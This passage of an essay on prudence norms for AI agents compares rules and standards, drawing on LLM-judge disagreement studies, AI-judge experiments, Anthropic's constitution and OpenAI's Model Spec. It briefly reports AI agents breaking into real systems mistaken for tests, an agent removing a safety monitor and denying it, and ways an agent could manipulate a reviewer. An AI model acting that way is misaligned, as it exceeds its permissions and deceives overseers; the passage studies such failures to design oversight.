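*D* = −Σ *P*(*y*)·log₂ *P*(*y*),

where the sum runs over the possible verdicts. It is 0 if all five judges agree. With two possible verdicts, a split of four to one gives 0.72 and a split of three to two gives 0.97, so a single dissenter already produces most of the possible score.

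In a first round, judges applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations. On 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. Two rules, one about recognising a right to equality and the other about desiring only humanity's benefit, split the judges more than 85% of the time. The rule about caution, the closest to a norm of prudence, was among the five with the highest entropy. The judges then applied those five to the full set of 5,000 conversations.

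These figures probably exaggerate how often the judges disagreed about hard cases. A strict reader could conclude that an answer to a spreadsheet question fails to "clearly recognize" a right to equality because it doesn't mention equality, while a relaxed reader would think the rule irrelevant. This is a different kind of disagreement from one between two engineers about deleting an untested backup. A company would normally use one reviewer, not five, though replacing that reviewer with another model could still change the norm.

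Courts limit this sort of disagreement partly through shared conventions for reading statutes. The researchers adapted twelve of these conventions into instructions for the judges. One told them to read the rule narrowly, and another to read it broadly in light of its purpose. For each of the five most disputed rules, including the one about caution, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no such instruction. But no instruction helped with every rule. Many helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, while only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

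Rewriting the rules had a large effect, though in a different test with five other rules. One model simulated twelve interpreters by following each of the twelve instructions in turn. A second model proposed new wordings, and the system searched for those that reduced disagreement.

| Original: the answer must | Revised: the answer must | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
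| Respect everyone's privacy and property | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement fell by between 72% and 95%. The first row suggests that this happened because the new wording requires less. A soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, but it clearly does not promote it, so there is little doubt that it meets the new rule. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change of meaning. Even so, He and colleagues acknowledge that a more consistent rule may not be the one its makers intended.

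They did not try to rewrite the rule about caution. The company could rewrite its own norm as "delete nothing without a tested backup", and the judges would presumably agree about nearly every case. But the company would then have replaced its norm with a rule that misfires in the ways already described.

### Machines that follow the law

Eric Posner, who criticised Kaplow's model, later worked with Saran to test GPT-4o on a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment (*Judge AI*, Posner and Saran 2025). The materials varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment behaved like the model, and no prompt that Posner and Saran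 tried made the model behave like the judges.

Their later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, compares GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the case concerns a driver who has an accident that injures a friend riding in the car. The judges had to decide which state's law applied. A rule governed this choice for some of them, and a standard for others. The traditional American rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened, while the modern standard favours the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The experiment also varied where the accident happened and how sympathetic the parties were.

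GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard. The judges reached it in 52% of cases. They did slightly better with the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This weakens the objection that standards are unpredictable, at least when a machine applies them. It is compatible with the results about the 56 rules because the two tasks had little in common. Choice of law is a technical subject with many decided cases, and *Silicon Formalism* tested one model on a question that had a right answer. The other study used five different models as judges, and nobody had told them what counts as cautious in a conversation about spreadsheets. A standard's predictability seems to depend less on its wording than on whether its users share a body of decisions about it.

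Verdicts can also be consistent but bad, as they would be if a reviewer approved every deletion. If every driver had obeyed Holmes's rule about getting out at railway crossings, some would have been in more danger. Posner raised this doubt about consistency in an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" after observing that students apply the law as rigidly as the models do.

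The bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton noted the same argument from *Judge AI* with some amusement. The argument is that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome, and that the model's resemblance to students is a sign that it is worse than professionals, since nobody thinks students are better judges.

That inference is shaky because it assumes that the professionals' departures improved their decisions, which the experiment cannot establish. Leniency towards a sympathetic war criminal might be mercy or bias. In the car accident case, some of the judges' departures were ordinary mistakes about the facts or the law. For an agent's reviewer, ignoring sympathy is an advantage, because a polite or desperate request does not make a deletion safer. But ignoring a note from the auditors because no rule mentions notes would be a serious fault, and these experiments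 did not test for it.

They do suggest a way to audit a reviewer whose explanations nobody can fully trust. Posner doubts that the reasons a model gives are the ones that led to its decision, and Reed and colleagues make the same point about agents. But an auditor can replay a case with one fact changed. She could show the company's reviewer the proposal to delete the exports with and without the yearly audit job, which should change the verdict. She could also vary the agent's tone or the urgency of the engineer's message and check that the verdict stays the same. A few hundred such pairs would reveal what the reviewer responds to, even if its weights remain unreadable, and how easily a persuasive agent could manipulate it.

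### Absolute limits

Few developers choose between rules and judgment outright. The simplest mixture sets a few absolute limits and leaves everything else to judgment.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced Claude's list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, weigh rules against judgment much as the lawyers do. Clear rules make behaviour predictable and violations easy to identify. They also do not require trust in the good sense of whoever follows them, and are harder to get round by manipulation. Judgment adapts better to unanticipated situations.

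The document generally favours judgment and reserves rules for cases where errors are so harmful that predictability is critical, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. One of its "hard constraints" is never to give serious help to an attack with biological weapons. By the same criteria, the company's ban on publishing passwords should be a rule, but its norm about deletions mostly should not. However, the reviewers discussed earlier missed enough dangerous actions that one could call their judgment insufficiently robust, and the second criterion would then support more rules.

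Askell and Carlsmith also have a reason for preferring judgment that has no close parallel in law. They think that training a model on a narrow rule can change its behaviour much more widely, which a speed limit does not usually do to drivers. If developers teach a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does the person no good, the model may learn that it is the kind of thing that protects itself before it helps anyone.

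Anthropic likewise believes that models need to understand why they should behave in a certain way to generalise to new situations. These statements describe its current understanding, not experimental results. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same verdicts, give only one the reasons, and compare them on cases neither had seen. For a norm of prudence, the test would also need to include cases in which a model could use the reasons to justify a clever exception.

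Anthropic trains the model to respect the hard constraints in such a document, but no separate program has to block actions that violate them. A hard constraint therefore depends on the model recognising that it applies, and the Claude models that mistook real companies for simulated ones show how that can fail. If a limit has to be absolute and a program can check it, the company should also enforce it in the program.

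### Defaults and presumptive rules

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes a small set of hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from a larger set of defaults, which they can. Some defaults change only on explicit instruction. For example, the model should argue for one side only if the user asks it to, not because she seems likely to welcome it. Weaker defaults, such as those about tone, can change in response to hints in the context.

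OpenAI's defaults are close to presumptive rules, but they give way to somebody's instruction, whereas a presumptive rule gives way to strong reasons in the case, whoever notices them. A presumptive rule is therefore entrenched, in Schauer's sense, only up to a point. The difficulty is deciding how strong the reasons must be.

Suppose the company's rule is to deny any deletion without a tested backup. With the earlier costs of $20,000 for a lost directory and $8 for a needless denial, making an exception saves money only if the chance of a loss is below one in 2,500, so a reviewer would have to be more than 99.96% sure that the deletion was harmless. If the reviewer was wrong in one of every 500 cases where it reported that much confidence, each exception would cost $40 on average to save $8, and the company would do better to allow no exceptions.

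Now suppose the server will stop in twenty minutes, the stoppage would cost $5,000, and nothing else will free enough space. The exception is then worthwhile if the chance of a loss is below 25%. It is easier to justify because following the rule now costs more, although the reviewer is no more reliable. This suggests that a company should let its reviewer set aside a presumptive rule because a denial would be expensive, and seldom because the reviewer feels confident. A program can also check whether a stoppage is approaching, so the agent cannot obtain an exception just by arguing well.

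In arguing for written guidance, OpenAI accepts that a capable model can often work out the right behaviour for itself, but observes that the model rarely has full information about the user's situation or other safeguards. Specific guidance can make up for this by condensing many judgments into a form that gives similar answers to similar requests. The argument from missing facts can therefore also support rules, because a person who writes a rule at leisure may have more information about the company's legal duties and its other systems than a reviewer given one command and a short log.

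OpenAI also argues that intelligence cannot settle which trade-offs people want, and that ambiguity becomes a bigger problem as agents do more. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people outside the company would have nothing definite to debate. But OpenAI does not expect rules to capture everything important. The Spec lists considerations for the side effects of an agent's actions, including whether an action is irreversible, is proportionate to the goal or would be a bad surprise. As with the list in the law on trustees, the model has to balance these considerations against finishing the task.

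In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations "their instructions don't explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision drops most of the detailed style guidance and expands the guidance on side effects. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most rules remain defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection.

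The change may be smaller than it sounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy. The "red lines", commitments about human safety and human rights that were already in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), are the same. He still reads the Spec as rules of action, in contrast to Claude's constitution, which emphasizes character. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases.

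Two of the changes Mowshowitz describes concern prudence. Users previously could not override the principle of controlling side effects, but now they can by explicit instruction. However, a new rule that users cannot override requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task appears to be a simulation, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. This rule is aimed at the mistake the Claude models made when they broke into real systems during tests. Mowshowitz objects that it should cover all effects, not only side effects. The incidents support his objection, since attacking the target was the assigned task, and a model could have read the rule as applying only to damage elsewhere.

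Under the new Spec, a model may also remind a user of something she might regret, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". This matches the earlier point that the owners of the exports have not agreed to a deletion just because a model predicts they would.

Neither company's models follow these documents completely. OpenAI acknowledges this about its models, and Constantin notes that a week before the new version came out, OpenAI had reported an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from the developers' own specifications, using other models as judges, and found gaps in consistency of up to 20%. Users can therefore learn from a published norm what the developer wants, but only roughly what the model will do.

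### Past decisions as precedent

Courts make standards more predictable by following their earlier decisions, and in Kaplow's model a standard turns into a rule once a first decision binds later courts. A company could do something similar by storing each of its reviewer's decisions with the facts that supported it. When an agent proposed a new deletion, the system would retrieve the most similar cases, and the reviewer would have to follow them or explain how the new case differed. Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang have tried basing decisions by people and models on past cases.

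Suppose the reviewer has refused to delete the exports because the yearly audit uses them. A month later, an agent on another server wants to delete old payroll files, which a different audit uses. The agent can learn from the first decision that audits matter, and check the audit schedule before proposing anything. An engineer who disagrees with the refusal can argue against a specific reason. This is also a way of compiling norms into constraints, but it happens after the facts of a real case are known, so no one has to imagine them.

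The method has the faults of precedent. Trust law shows how reasonable decisions about particular investments can harden into bad general categories, and if a reviewer's first decision is wrong, following it repeats the mistake. GPT-4o followed precedent closely in the war crimes experiment, which suggests that models may follow past decisions too readily. Someone must also decide which cases are similar, and age, size and location are poor guides when the relevant fact is an audit. An agent trained to get its proposals accepted might even collect approvals for harmless proposals and then cite them to justify a harmful deletion.

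Courts correct their mistakes partly through appeals, but as He and colleagues note, AI training has nothing comparable. A company could cheaply add an appeals process by sending a sample of the reviewer's decisions, and every decision that departs from an earlier one, to a stronger model or a senior engineer who can overrule them. Only decisions upheld on this second review would count as precedents. The company could also let precedents expire when the servers change, which courts do not do.

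### Borrowing the law's standards

Some legal scholars would skip much of this work by holding agents to existing legal standards. Nay, for example, proposes teaching models from legal data. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should design agents to refuse to break a core set of laws even when their users order them to, as a decent employee would. They worry about completely loyal agents that will do anything, which they call "AI henchmen". They think the law could impose duties on agents without making them legal persons.

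Negligence law is an attractive source of prudence norms because it has thousands of decided cases, many of which models have been trained on. Users already have the same duty, so a lawyer or an insurer can tell them roughly what it requires. The legal standard also protects outsiders. An agent that copied its user's attitude to risk might have let Menlove leave his hayrick in a dangerous state, whereas the law required him to consider the danger to Vaughan's cottages, whatever he preferred.

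Published decisions mostly concern acts that ended badly and led to a dispute, so they contain few examples of careful conduct that gave nobody reason to complain. Posner adds that judges' opinions give the "official story" of their decisions, which may leave out what actually influenced them. A model trained on opinions learns only that story. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for an agent or a machine depends on which risks somebody could foresee, and that becomes unclear when an AI system chooses its own means.

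Courts would also have to settle what a reasonable agent can do. An engineer might be excused for not reading every job schedule before she deletes a directory, because reading them would take her all afternoon. An agent could read them in seconds, so its burden *B* in Hand's formula is much smaller, and it might be required to take a precaution that would be excessive for her.

Finally, negligence law deals with harm to others. If the fire had burned only Menlove's own barn, nobody could have sued him, although he would have been just as careless. If the exports belong to the company, deleting them may break no law, but the company would still want its agent to refuse.
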